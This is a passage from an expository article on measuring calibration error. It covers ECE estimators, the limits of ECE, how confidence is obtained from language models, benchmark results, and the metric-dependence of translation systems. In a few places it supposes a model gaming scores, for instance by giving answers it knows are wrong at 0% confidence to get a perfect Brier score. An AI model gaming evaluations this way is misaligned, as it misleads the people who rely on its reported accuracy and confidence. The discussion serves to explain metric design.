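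Every estimator needs some assumption about the curve, because the true frequency could jump up and down between the scores in the sample, and no amount of data would rule this out. Chatterjee and Barber adapt a theorem to show that if a system's scores fill an interval around 0.5, then for every estimator and every sample size there is a population for which the expected estimate of squared ECE is off by at least 0.125. Even when the number of possible inputs is finite, the sample size needed can grow with the square root of that number, according to *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025).

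### Smooth curves instead of bins

Posocco and Bonnefoy replace bins with kernel density estimation, which turns a set of points into a smooth density by putting a small bump on each. They estimate the density of all scores, f(s), and the density of the scores of positive cases, f(s | Y = 1). Bayes' rule then gives the calibration curve:

$$c(s)=\frac{P(Y=1)\,f(s\mid Y=1)}{f(s)}$$

The ECE estimate is the average distance between this curve and the diagonal, weighted by f(s). The width of the bumps, or *bandwidth*, plays the same role as bin width. Posocco and Bonnefoy set it with Silverman's rule, a standard formula, so the user has nothing to tune.

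Posocco and Bonnefoy tested the method on 540 score distributions from classifiers trained on artificial data, using two million further cases to compute the true ECE almost exactly. For top-label ECE, it was the best estimator at almost every sample size from 30 to 500, though many estimators performed about equally well above 300 cases. For class-wise ECE, no estimator was clearly best, probably because scores for single classes cluster near 0 and 1, where Silverman's rule works badly. All the estimators were so inaccurate on the smallest samples that Posocco and Bonnefoy advise against measuring calibration at all with so few cases.

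This success doesn't extend to every kernel method. Roelofs and colleagues tested a different one, by Zhang and others, on scores like those of real image classifiers and found it far more biased than any kind of binning. It had done well in its original tests, which used smoother artificial data. Posocco and Bonnefoy also tested their estimator on artificial data, so it may have the same problem with bunched scores.

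### A small nudge can change ECE from 0 to almost 0.5

If half of all cases are positive and a system scores every case 0.5, the system is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is 0. If it instead scores every positive case 0.501 and every negative case 0.499, its scores are slightly better, because each is closer to the right answer. But now all cases scored 0.501 are positive and all cases scored 0.499 are negative, so each score differs from the observed frequency of positives by 0.499, and ECE rises to 0.499.

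*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to show that ECE is discontinuous, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in the scores can change ECE by almost 0.5. Binning doesn't solve the problem. With 10 equal-width bins, an edge at 0.5 separates the two groups and binned ECE is about 0.5, but with 15 bins both groups fall into the middle bin and binned ECE is 0.

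They propose to measure the *distance from calibration* instead, which is the smallest average change to the scores that would make them calibrated:

$$\text{dCE}(f)=\inf_{g\ \text{calibrated}} E\,\bigl|f(X)-g(X)\bigr|$$

Here f(X) is the system's score for input X, and g ranges over all calibrated ways of scoring the same inputs. In the example, moving every score back to 0.5 changes each one by 0.001, so the distance is at most 0.001.

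The distance from calibration is never larger than ECE. Replacing every score s with the true frequency c(s) always produces calibrated scores, and the average size of that change is ECE by definition. A smaller change may also produce calibrated scores, as in the example. *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (2024) proves the same inequality for forecasts issued one after another. A low ECE therefore guarantees a short distance, but a high ECE may overstate the miscalibration. Błasiok and colleagues expect it to do so greatly for neural networks that give every case a different score.

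The distance is hard to compute because it depends on the inputs as well as on scores and outcomes. Błasiok and colleagues proved that scores and outcomes alone determine it only up to a square, so a measure built from them may not distinguish a distance of 0.01 from one of about 0.1. They suggest that people who want to keep using binned ECE shift all the bin edges together by a random amount and add the average bin width to the result to get an upper bound on the distance. With 15 bins the added width is 0.067, so a binned ECE of 0.03 guarantees only that the distance is below about 0.10, even before sampling noise.

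Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, offer a more convenient measure, SmoothECE. It averages the residuals of cases with nearby scores, using a bell-shaped weight K of width σ, and then adds up the absolute values:

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma=\int_0^1\Bigl|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i K_\sigma(t-s_i)\,(y_i-s_i)\Bigr|\,dt$$

A larger σ cancels more of the residuals and lowers the result. The method uses the one value of σ that equals the resulting error, and Lane explains that a binary search can find it. If the error is 0.05, the calculation has smoothed over scores within roughly 0.05 of each other. In the example with 0.499 and 0.501, the residuals of the two groups cancel almost completely, so SmoothECE is close to zero. Błasiok and Nakkiran proved that with this bandwidth SmoothECE stays within fixed powers of the distance from calibration. They also released a Python package, relplot, that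 computes SmoothECE and draws the matching reliability diagram.

It is less clear how much the discontinuity matters in practice. In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues (2024) identified exactly where ECE has such jumps and examined what they mean for existing results. For most users, the discontinuity is most likely to show up as an ECE value that changes when the bin edges move, so recomputing ECE with a few different numbers of bins is a quick check.

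### V-ECE: calibration error as the gain from recalibrating

A system's scores are miscalibrated if a recalibration map can improve them, and the largest possible improvement measures how miscalibrated they are. For squared gaps, this follows from Murphy's decomposition, in which the reliability term is the system's Brier score minus the lowest Brier score that any recalibration of its scores could achieve. *V-ECE* (2026), by Eugène Berta, Sacha Braun and colleagues, extends the idea to absolute gaps, and therefore to ordinary ECE.

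The extension depends on the right definition of "gain". Let g be a recalibration map. For a case with score s and outcome y, the gain is

$$\begin{cases} y-s & \text{if } g(s)>s\\ s-y & \text{if } g(s)<s\end{cases}$$

and zero if g leaves the score alone. Take the cases with a score of 0.8 and a true frequency of 0.6 again. If g lowers the score, the average gain is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which is exactly the gap. If g raises it, the average gain is −0.2. So at each score the expected gain is the true gap if g moves the score in the right direction, and minus the gap if it doesn't.

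No map can have an expected gain above ECE, and a map that always moves scores in the right direction reaches that maximum, however far it moves them. Lowering a score of 0.8 to 0.79 or to 0.3 gives the same gain of 0.2. Under the Brier score, lowering it to 0.3 would overshoot and produce a loss of 0.05. Estimating ECE this way only requires the sign of each gap, which is much easier to learn than its size. Mistakes about the sign are most likely where the gap is small, and there they have little effect on the estimate.

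In practice nobody knows the best map, so V-ECE learns one:

1. Divide the labelled cases at random into five groups.
2. Fit a recalibration map on four of them.
3. Compute the average gain on the fifth.
4. Repeat until each group has been the held-out one, and average the results. If the average is negative, report zero.

The map is fitted without the outcomes used to test it in step 3, so it can't fit their noise. Its expected gain is therefore at most the true ECE, which makes the estimate a *lower bound in expectation*. A single estimate can still be too high by chance, and reporting negative estimates as zero slightly weakens the guarantee. Binned ECE has no such guarantee because it uses the same outcomes to estimate the curve and to measure the distance to it.

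No unbiased estimator of ECE exists, which is a reason to accept a lower bound. If a system always gives 0.5 for events that occur with frequency θ, its ECE is |θ − 0.5|. With n cases, the expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in θ, and no polynomial equals |θ − 0.5| for every θ, because |θ − 0.5| has a sharp corner at 0.5 and polynomials are smooth.

A better map gives a tighter bound. The default combines temperature scaling with gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. It takes about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 cases on a laptop for yes-or-no outcomes.

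Berta, Braun and colleagues compared V-ECE with other estimators on the predictions of 176 binary and 168 multiclass classifiers, eight for each of 43 datasets. The true ECE of a real classifier is unknown, so they used another model to estimate each classifier's calibration curve from separate data, treated that curve as the truth, and drew new outcomes from it. This makes the true ECE known while keeping the patterns of error realistic. The test sets had between 915 and 10,177 cases.

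These are some of the results for binary ECE, from the paper's appendix. The relative error is the sum of all absolute errors divided by the sum of the true values:

| Estimator | Relative error | Median estimate ÷ truth | Estimates above truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-ECE, default map | 22% | 0.84 | 27% |
| 15 equal-mass bins | 28% | 1.21 | 75% |
| 15 equal-width bins | 34% | 1.33 | 88% |
| SmoothECE | 37% | 1.43 | 87% |
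| Kernel regression | 88% | 2.20 | 97% |

SmoothECE is at a disadvantage here because it estimates a smoothed quantity rather than ECE itself. A V-ECE variant with a simple three-parameter map did slightly better than the default V-ECE. In the main text, the default and 15 equal-mass bins are statistically tied, but in the appendix table, where the figures differ a little, the default is significantly better. Either way, someone with a yes-or-no outcome and a few thousand cases loses little by using equal-mass bins, as long as they remember that the resulting estimate is probably too high.

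The case for V-ECE is stronger with more than two classes. It was the most accurate estimator for all three multiclass errors in the benchmark. The only existing competitor, a kernel method, overestimated 99% of the time, according to the main text. However, V-ECE typically recovered only about 70% of the absolute error and 30% of the squared error.

V-ECE was worse than SmoothECE at ranking models by calibration. For binary ECE, the appendix gives V-ECE a rank correlation with the true order of 0.62, against 0.73 for SmoothECE (0.66 and 0.78 in the accompanying table). An estimator that overstates every model's error by a similar amount still ranks the models correctly. All the classifiers used tabular data, and many of the binary ones were already well calibrated (median true ECE 0.012), so the comparison may come out differently for language models or badly calibrated systems.

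### Confidence intervals

An ECE estimate needs a confidence interval, usually obtained with the bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement many times and measures how much ECE varies. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error*, found that bootstrap intervals contain the true value less often than they should, especially when the calibration error is small. A likely reason is that the observed gaps between confidence and accuracy already contain noise, and resampling adds more. Lane mentions the bootstrap for SmoothECE intervals, and the same caution probably applies.

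Sun and colleagues derive a confidence interval for squared ECE from a debiased binned estimate. This is difficult because the estimate's error shrinks with the sample size n at different rates for calibrated and miscalibrated systems. If a bin has a true gap d and random noise e, its squared gap is d² + 2de + e². When d is not zero, the middle term dominates the error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. When d is zero, only e² is left, and it shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to 1/n for a fixed number of bins. Their method handles both cases and includes zero in the interval if the estimate is small enough to have come from a calibrated system. In their tests, the intervals were valid and shorter than those from two other general-purpose methods.

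An interval that includes zero means that the data can't distinguish the system from a calibrated one, which can easily happen when the sample is small. Roelofs and colleagues simulated how often a test would detect miscalibration of a given size, allowing 5% false alarms. Detecting a root-mean-square error of 2 percentage points required more than 10,000 cases, even with the monotonic sweep. With fewer than 500 cases, the test reliably detected only errors above 10 points. A study of 300 patients can therefore find "no significant miscalibration" even when the errors are large enough to matter to the patients.

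### When the outcomes themselves are wrong

In the earlier example of label errors, an annotator who mislabelled 10% of cases made a true frequency of 0.90 look like 0.82. If three such annotators make independent mistakes, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time and the observed frequency is 0.878. The remaining error of 0.022 is still larger than the median ECE in the V-ECE benchmark.

Hanada and Futami correct each label before computing ECE. Let a be the chance that the annotator calls a negative case positive, and b the chance that they call a positive case positive. A label A (1 or 0) becomes

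$$U=\frac{A-a}{b-a}$$

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, a positive label becomes 1.125 and a negative one becomes −0.125. Neither value is a possible outcome, but their average is correct, at (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.90. One then computes binned ECE with U in place of the outcome.

The correction magnifies noise. At a true frequency of 0.9, the corrected labels in this example have 2.6 times the variance of clean labels, so reaching the same precision requires 2.6 times as many cases. Errors in a and b also carry over into the result, and more evaluation data does not remove them.

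If a and b are unknown, two annotators can be enough to estimate them without clean labels. Hanada and Futami split the cases into a low-score and a high-score group. In each group, they record how often the first annotator says "positive", how often the second does, and how often both do. These six frequencies determine six unknowns, namely two error rates for each annotator and the true share of positives in each group. The two groups must have different shares of positives, and the annotators must make their mistakes independently. Independence is doubtful if both annotators are language models with similar training, or if some cases are hard for everyone.

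### Which estimator to use

The choice of estimator depends mainly on how many labelled cases there are and how the ECE estimate will be used. The sample sizes below are rough and assume reliable labels and a yes-or-no outcome, unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 500 cases | Report the signed mean gap with a confidence interval. If an ECE is necessary, use Posocco and Bonnefoy's kernel method for top-label scores, and treat errors below 10 points as undetectable. |
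| 500 to 10,000 cases | Use V-ECE, or equal-mass bins (about n^(1/3) of them) together with the simulated noise floor. |
| More than 10,000 cases | Use equal-mass bins or the monotonic sweep. Check that the result is stable when the number of bins changes. |
| Full list of class probabilities | Use V-ECE, and expect it to be too low. |
| Ranking several models | Use SmoothECE or one fixed binning rule, on the same cases for every model. |
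| Deciding whether a system is calibrated at all | Use Sun and colleagues' interval, and state how large an error the sample could have detected. |
| Calibration curve likely to be jagged | Use the ranking approach, with a large sample. |
| Unreliable labels | Estimate the annotators' error rates and correct the labels before using a binned estimator. |

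## What the number does and does not tell you

A low ECE means that, on average over the test cases, the scores are close to the observed frequencies. The scores can still be useless, or badly wrong for a particular kind of case.

### Perfectly calibrated and useless

Dawid's forecaster, who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, has an ECE of zero. To measure what she is missing, suppose a barometer sorts days into two groups. The pressure is low on a quarter of days, and it rains on 90% of those. It rains on 10% of the other days, which makes 30% overall. Suppose also that nothing else helps predict rain.

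Let q(X) be the chance of rain given everything one could know about the day. The Brier score then splits into three parts, none of which can be negative:

$$BS = \underbrace{E[(S-c(S))^2]}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{E[(c(S)-q(X))^2]}_{\text{missed information}} + \underbrace{E[q(X)(1-q(X))]}_{\text{irreducible uncertainty}}$$

As shown earlier, the expected squared error for a single day is (S − q)² + q(1 − q). Among days that share a score, q varies around an average of c(S), so the average of (S − q)² is the miscalibration, (S − c(S))², plus the variance of q. Averaged over all days, the miscalibration is Murphy's reliability term, and the other two parts, the variance of q and q(1 − q), add up to his uncertainty minus his resolution. Forecasting specialists call this sum *refinement*.

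| Forecasts | ECE | Miscalibration | Missed information | Irreducible | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 90% at low pressure, otherwise 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 70% at low pressure, otherwise 30% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The forecaster who says 70% or 30% has a high ECE, but he is much more useful than the one who always says 30%. A listener who knows his record can read his 70% as 90% and his 30% as 10%, which gives the best forecasts possible from his scores. Recalibration can't help the constant forecaster distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, because she gives every event the same score.

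Even a constant forecast can help check other forecasts. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a calibrated reference model that always gives an investment a 50% chance of doubling. A second model says 10% half the time and 70% the other half, which averages 40%. If the reference is calibrated, we can tell without seeing any outcomes that the second model is 10 percentage points too low on average, so its ECE is at least 0.10.

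### Two groups behind one score

Suppose a system answers equal numbers of history and arithmetic questions and gives every answer a score of 0.6. It gets 90% of the history questions and 30% of the arithmetic questions right. Its overall accuracy is 60%, so its ECE is zero, even though the score is 0.3 below its accuracy on history and 0.3 above its accuracy on arithmetic. Its Brier score is 0.24, of which 0.09 comes from ignoring the difference between the subjects, 0.15 from irreducible uncertainty, and none from miscalibration.

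Recalibrating the score can't fix this, since any function of the score moves both groups to the same new value. Fixing it takes a separate map for each group, which only works for groups that someone has thought of. Training a model to predict the outcome from the full input and the score can reveal others. If this model gets a lower Brier score on held-out cases than the best recalibration of the score alone, the input helps distinguish answers that have the same score but different chances of being correct. Hidden groups also mean that a low ECE can rise when the mix of questions changes. With only arithmetic questions, the same system would have an ECE of 0.3.

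Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open-weight language models to predict, before answering a factual multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. On questions close to the training data, the trained confidence tracked accuracy. In other domains, it tracked consistency, or how concentrated the model's answers were on one option. A model can consistently choose the same wrong answer, so in those domains its confidence will tend to be as high for such errors as for facts it knows.

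### Why values from different tests don't rank

The possible range of ECE depends on how common the outcome is. The gap between a score s and its observed frequency c(s) can't exceed s + c(s), so ECE can't exceed the average score plus the average outcome. For a disease that affects 1% of patients, with scores that also average 1%, ECE is at most 0.02. A program that gives every patient a score of 0 has an ECE of 0.01, which would be an excellent result for an event that happens half the time.

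ECE also depends on the difficulty of the test. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, 2026) found that language models are most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. In an extreme case, a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.75. It is underconfident on an easy test where it gets 90% right and overconfident on a hard test where it gets 60% right, and its ECE is 0.15 on both. On an equal mixture of the two tests, it gets 75% right, so its ECE is zero.

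A third problem is that a test may include very few cases in part of the score range. *Can You Trust the Confidence?* (2026), a benchmark for models that extract information from documents, points out that existing test sets consist mostly of clean documents, which leaves too few cases to assess calibration where accuracy is low. The benchmark therefore uses documents degraded in 20 controlled ways, giving 1,346 variants and over 70,000 extracted items to check. This is a good way to see the whole calibration curve, but the ECE of the degraded collection describes a mix of documents that probably no office receives, so it shouldn't be read as the error to expect in use.

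When two systems differ in accuracy, it helps to compare each one's ECE with the ECE it would have if it claimed 100% confidence in every answer, which is 1 − accuracy. An ECE of 0.40 is a clear improvement on this baseline if the system is right 10% of the time, since the baseline is then 0.90, but no improvement if it is right 60% of the time, since the baseline is then also 0.40.

### The gap near a decision threshold

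Many people use a score only to choose between two actions. Suppose a company can accept an answer unchecked or pay $1 for a person to check it, and an uncaught mistake costs $10. If the answer is right with probability p, accepting it costs $10(1 − p) on average, so accepting is cheaper than checking when p is above 0.9.

Two hypothetical systems each give 1,000 answers. In each system, 200 answers have a score of 0.95, 200 have a score of 0.5, and the remaining 600 have calibrated scores.

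- In system A, the answers scored 0.95 are right 80% of the time, and those scored 0.5 are right half the time.
- In system B, the answers scored 0.95 are right 95% of the time, and those scored 0.5 are right 35% of the time.

Systems A and B both have an ECE of 0.03. With system A, the company accepts 200 answers, 40 of them wrong. The mistakes cost $400, while checking all 200 answers would have cost $200. With system B, the company loses nothing, because it sends answers scored 0.5 to a person whether they are right 50% or 35% of the time.

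In general, if a mistake costs L and the threshold is t, miscalibration costs L·|c(s) − t| per case when t lies between s and c(s), and nothing otherwise. When t lies between them, c(s) is no farther from t than from s. Using the raw scores instead of the calibration curve therefore loses at most L × ECE per case on average, whatever the threshold. I think this is the best practical reason to want a low ECE. In the example, the limit is $0.30 per answer, and system A loses $0.20.

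A high ECE may do no harm at a particular threshold. Someone who knows the threshold in advance should collect most of their labels from cases that score near or above it, and report the accuracy of the accepted answers.

Some systems have a confidence threshold but no visible score. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model to answer only if its confidence is at least a stated level, and otherwise to write "I am not sure." One test removes none, one or both of the two paragraphs that a question depends on, to see whether the model abstains when evidence is missing. ECE can't be computed without scores, but one can still check whether answers given under a 90% threshold are right at least 90% of the time, though a model that abstains too often can also pass this check.

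ECE also largely misses rare but very confident mistakes, because they barely change an average. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) compared several language models on a measure of how useful their confidence is for decisions. They found that models with similar ECE could differ greatly on this measure because of highly overconfident errors.

### Getting a score out of a language model

A weather forecaster publishes a probability. A language model produces text, and researchers have several ways to get a score for it.

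The most direct source of a confidence score is the model's *token probabilities*, the probabilities it computes for each possible next word or part of a word. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of "B" can serve as the score. This works less well for free text, because a sentence's probability depends on its wording as well as its truth. Many commercial providers also don't release these probabilities. Kong and colleagues had them for three 8-billion-parameter models, and corrected the final models using better-calibrated versions from before the later stages of training. The correction needed no labels and reduced ECE by over 40% on common benchmarks.

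Researchers can also ask the model for a percentage. This takes one call and works with any model, but the answers bunch at a few round values. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) spreads out the scores by weighting each percentage the model might state by its token probability. If a model would write "90" with probability 0.7 and "60" with probability 0.3, the weighted score is 81. This improved the scores by 2.3 points on a measure of how well they identify answers to withhold, without extra model calls. The measure depends on how the scores rank answers, so the improvement is little evidence of better calibration.

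Calibration also depends on how the request is worded. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero (2026) presented a model's answer as if the user had written it, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. This improved calibration by up to 26% without retraining.

Agreement among samples can serve as a confidence score without token probabilities or a number stated by the model. If a model is asked the same question 20 times and 15 of the answers agree, the score is 0.75. This takes 20 times as much compute as asking once. The score measures consistency, and it has the same weakness that Yax and colleagues found in trained confidence.

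When an agent carries out a task with many steps, a second model can read the record of the work and estimate whether it succeeded. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) tests this on software, office and other long tasks done by GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3, with GPT-5.6 Sol or the smaller Qwen-3.8 27B as the reader. The tests focus on harder problems, where success is less certain. That makes sense for comparing methods, but the calibration figures wouldn't apply to an agent's ordinary workload.

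A good ECE doesn't guarantee that any of these methods is sound. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) found that well-calibrated methods often fail simpler tests because the confidence changes when someone rewords the prompt, or stays the same when someone swaps in a different answer. An ECE figure therefore describes both the model and the way it was asked.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of academic subjects, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest have short answers. Each model gives an answer and a confidence, and another model, o3-mini, compares the answer with the official one. The published calibration error is the root-mean-square version of ECE, in percentage points.

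The original paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reported calibration errors above 70 for every model tested. But by August 2025, the most accurate model on Scale AI's leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, was right 25.3% of the time and had a calibration error of 50. The table adds later entries from the leaderboard's current version, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, with model names from Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column is 100 minus accuracy, which is the calibration error a model with the same accuracy would have if it always claimed to be certain.

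| Entry | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | If always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, August 2025 | 25.3 | 50 | 75 |
| Kimi K2.5 (by May 2026) | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (by May 2026) | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| Muse Spark (by May 2026) | 40.6 | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (by May 2026) | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (by May 2026) | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |
| Second place, November 2026 | 46.5 | 20 | 54 |
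| First place, November 2026 | 54.8 | 39 | 45 |

Calibration errors have fallen a lot since early 2025, but much of the drop comes from higher accuracy. The error of a model that always reported 100% confidence would have fallen from about 95 to 45 for that reason alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 51, was barely better than such a model would be at the same accuracy. The exception is the November runner-up, the only entry with an error below 34. Calibration figures also appear later than accuracy figures. Sonnet 5.5, marked as new in November 2026, has a listed accuracy of 46.1% but no listed calibration error.

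The way the organizers chose questions also raises the error. They sent a question to human reviewers only if several leading models of the time had failed it, or had done no better than chance if it was multiple-choice. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers a score of 0.8 and gets 200 wrong, an exam made up of those 200 questions would show 80% confidence and 0% accuracy. The effect is strongest for the models used as filters and weaker for later models, depending on how many of the same mistakes they make. The exam is therefore good evidence that models are overconfident on questions models tend to get wrong, but much weaker evidence about the questions people usually ask.

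People also read the calibration error as a sign of hallucination (confidently stated falsehoods). *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* objects that it measures only how well a model estimates the chance that an answer it has already given is right. A model that made up a false answer to every question and gave each one 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

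### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, published in July, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each. There were 50 questions of each of four kinds: spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, recall of particular words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The prompt asked for an answer and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explained that 25 means a random guess. Each model took the test three times. Refusals counted as a random answer with 25% confidence, so that models couldn't look better by declining hard questions. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

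These are some of the results, with ECE computed from ten equal-width bins:

| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.766 | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.745 | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.708 | 0.183 | 0.110 |
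| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.344 |

All of these models have successors. The differences at the top are too small to rank anyone by ECE, because a perfectly calibrated test-taker with the volunteer's Brier score could average an ECE of up to 0.058 on 200 questions from noise alone. Flash-Lite's ECE of 0.344 is far above that. Its confidence was nearly always near 25% or above 80%, and had little relation to whether the answer was right.

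Opus 4.5 has a worse ECE than Sonnet 4.5 but a better Brier score. This is probably because Opus got more questions right and was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, which more than made up for its poorer calibration.

Overconfidence on some question types and underconfidence on others partly cancel in the overall average. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial and word-recall questions but slightly underconfident on the unknowable ones. The better models were also underconfident on unknowable questions. They gave 25% as their confidence, as the prompt suggested for a guess, but were right more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that underconfidence is preferable to overconfidence, which is true in most uses. The underconfidence might also mean that the wrong options were easier to rule out than intended.

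ConfidenceBench's questions are private, which keeps the answers out of training data but also prevents outsiders from inspecting the questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?* (Nel, 2025) also keeps the answers out of training data, by using 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi whose outcomes came after the models' training ended, and anyone can check those outcomes.

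### Should proper scores replace ECE?

ffrench-Constant and colleagues chose the Brier score as their main measure because it needs no bins and rewards honest probabilities. ECE fails on both counts. Suppose a forecaster has said 60% on ten days and it rained on eight of them. She can improve her ECE by saying 60% on three more days that she knows will be dry, which brings the frequency of rain down to 8/13, or 62%. The Brier score charges her 0.36 for each of those three forecasts, when honest ones would have cost her nothing.

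The Brier score also has a sensible link to decisions. If mistakes carry a loss of 1 and every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average loss from a gap between s and c(s) is half the square of the gap. Someone who publishes scores for many users without knowing their thresholds therefore has good reason to care about squared gaps.

These are strong arguments against choosing between systems on ECE alone, and against training a system to minimize it. They are weaker arguments for dropping ECE, because a Brier score doesn't show how much of the error is miscalibration. In the rain example, the forecaster who said 70% or 30% scored 0.13, but a calibrated forecaster with a poor barometer could get the same score. The first forecaster's error can be remedied with a recalibration map, while the second forecaster needs a better barometer.

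ConfidenceBench has this problem with its baseline, which is guessing at random among four options and always giving 25% confidence. That baseline has a Brier score of 0.1875 and an ECE of zero. Five of the 15 models scored worse, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat as a sign of poor calibration. But a model that is right half the time and always gives 50% confidence also scores worse, at 0.25, even though it is perfectly calibrated. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the five, was right 67.3% of the time and scored 0.191. If it had given 67.3% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.220, so its confidence did help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

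When a model chooses the answer as well as the confidence, the Brier score isn't even safe from gaming. A model could give answers it knows to be wrong, with 0% confidence, and get a perfect score. Kong and colleagues use a loss that prevents this by giving credit for being right:

$$-\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] + (\text{confidence} - \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}])^2$$

If an answer is right with probability q, the expected loss is −q² + (confidence − q)². The loss is therefore lowest when a model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability as its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a lower loss (−0.724) than Claude Opus 4.6 (−0.657), although their Brier scores are the same.

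The difference between a proper score before and after the best possible recalibration measures miscalibration alone. *V-ECE* builds on this difference, which can be computed with any proper loss. With the logarithmic loss, it gives a calibration error that penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the average squared gap does. Berta, Braun and colleagues prove that no single fixed proper loss gives the average absolute gap, so their estimator needs a loss that changes with the score. Finding out how many percentage points the scores are off by on average still requires ECE, but a proper score on the same cases is a better guide for choosing between systems.

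## Measuring how far an automatic metric misstates quality

A developer who wants to compare ten translation systems can pay experts to rate thousands of sentences or run an *automatic metric*, a program that scores the output instead. The program may be a neural network trained to score translations or a language model prompted to grade them. Its scores can replace human ratings only if they can be converted into them. This is a calibration problem, because the conversion requires knowing the average human rating of outputs with a given metric score.

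von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, set out the parallel for machine translation. They took the argument from Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick, who had used it to estimate how common something is from a classifier's scores.

| Checking probabilities | Checking an automatic metric |
|---|---|
| Score | Metric value |
| Outcome | Human rating |
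| Calibration curve | Average human rating at each metric value, for one system |
| Diagonal | The same curve, fitted on all systems together |
| New domain | New system |

The pooled curve replaces the diagonal because a metric has its own scale. A predicted probability can be compared directly with an observed frequency, but a metric value of 0.8 needn't correspond to any particular human rating. The pooled curve gives the human rating expected from the metric value alone, when the system that produced the output is unknown.

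### Expected deviation and SysDep

Let h be the human rating and m the metric value of a random output from system k, and let f_k(m) be the average human rating of that system's outputs with metric value m. The system's average human rating is then

$$E[h_k]=\iint h\,p_k(h\mid m)\,p_k(m)\,dh\,dm=\int f_k(m)\,p_k(m)\,dm=E[f_k(m_k)]$$

The first step splits the joint distribution of ratings and metric values into two factors, and the second computes the inner average over h. For example, suppose 70% of a system's translations have a metric value of 0.9 and an average human rating of −1, and the other 30% have a metric value of 0.6 and an average rating of −8. The system's average rating is then 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × (−8) = −3.1.

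This identity always holds, but only with the system's own curve. Someone who ranks systems by their average metric values assumes, usually without noticing, that one curve fits them all. The *expected deviation* (ED) measures how wrong that assumption is for system k, where f_G is the pooled curve:

$$ED(k)=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_G(m_k^{(j)})-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_k(m_k^{(j)})$$

If the pooled curve in the example gives −2 at 0.9 and −7 at 0.6, it predicts an average rating of −3.5. The ED is −3.5 − (−3.1) = −0.4, so the metric underrates this system by 0.4 points.

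To compute EDs in practice:

1. Run all the systems on the same inputs, and collect metric values and human ratings.
2. Pool the pairs from all systems and fit one curve from metric value to human rating.
3. For each system, map every metric value through the curve and average the results.
4. Subtract the system's average human rating. A positive ED means that the metric overrates the system.

Fitting a separate curve for each system is unnecessary because the average of f_k over a system's own outputs is its average human rating. *System dependence* (SysDep) is the largest ED minus the smallest.

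### XCOMET on fifteen translation systems

von Däniken and colleagues applied the method to data from WMT23, the 2023 edition of an annual competition in machine translation. Fifteen systems had translated 1,976 segments from Chinese to English. XCOMET, a neural metric, scored all of them, and experts rated 1,177. The experts marked errors and each error cost points according to its severity, so 0 is perfect and worse translations have lower ratings. XCOMET was the best metric in the competition by correlation with human ratings. The curves came from isotonic regression, averaged over 200 resamples of the data.

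These are six of the fifteen systems:

| System | Human average (rank) | XCOMET average (rank) | Mapped to human scale | ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan-BridgeMT | −2.100 (1) | 0.889 (2) | −2.920 | −0.820 |
| GPT4-5shot | −2.305 (2) | 0.893 (1) | −2.800 | −0.494 |
| ONLINE-A | −3.785 (6) | 0.856 (8) | −3.812 | −0.027 |
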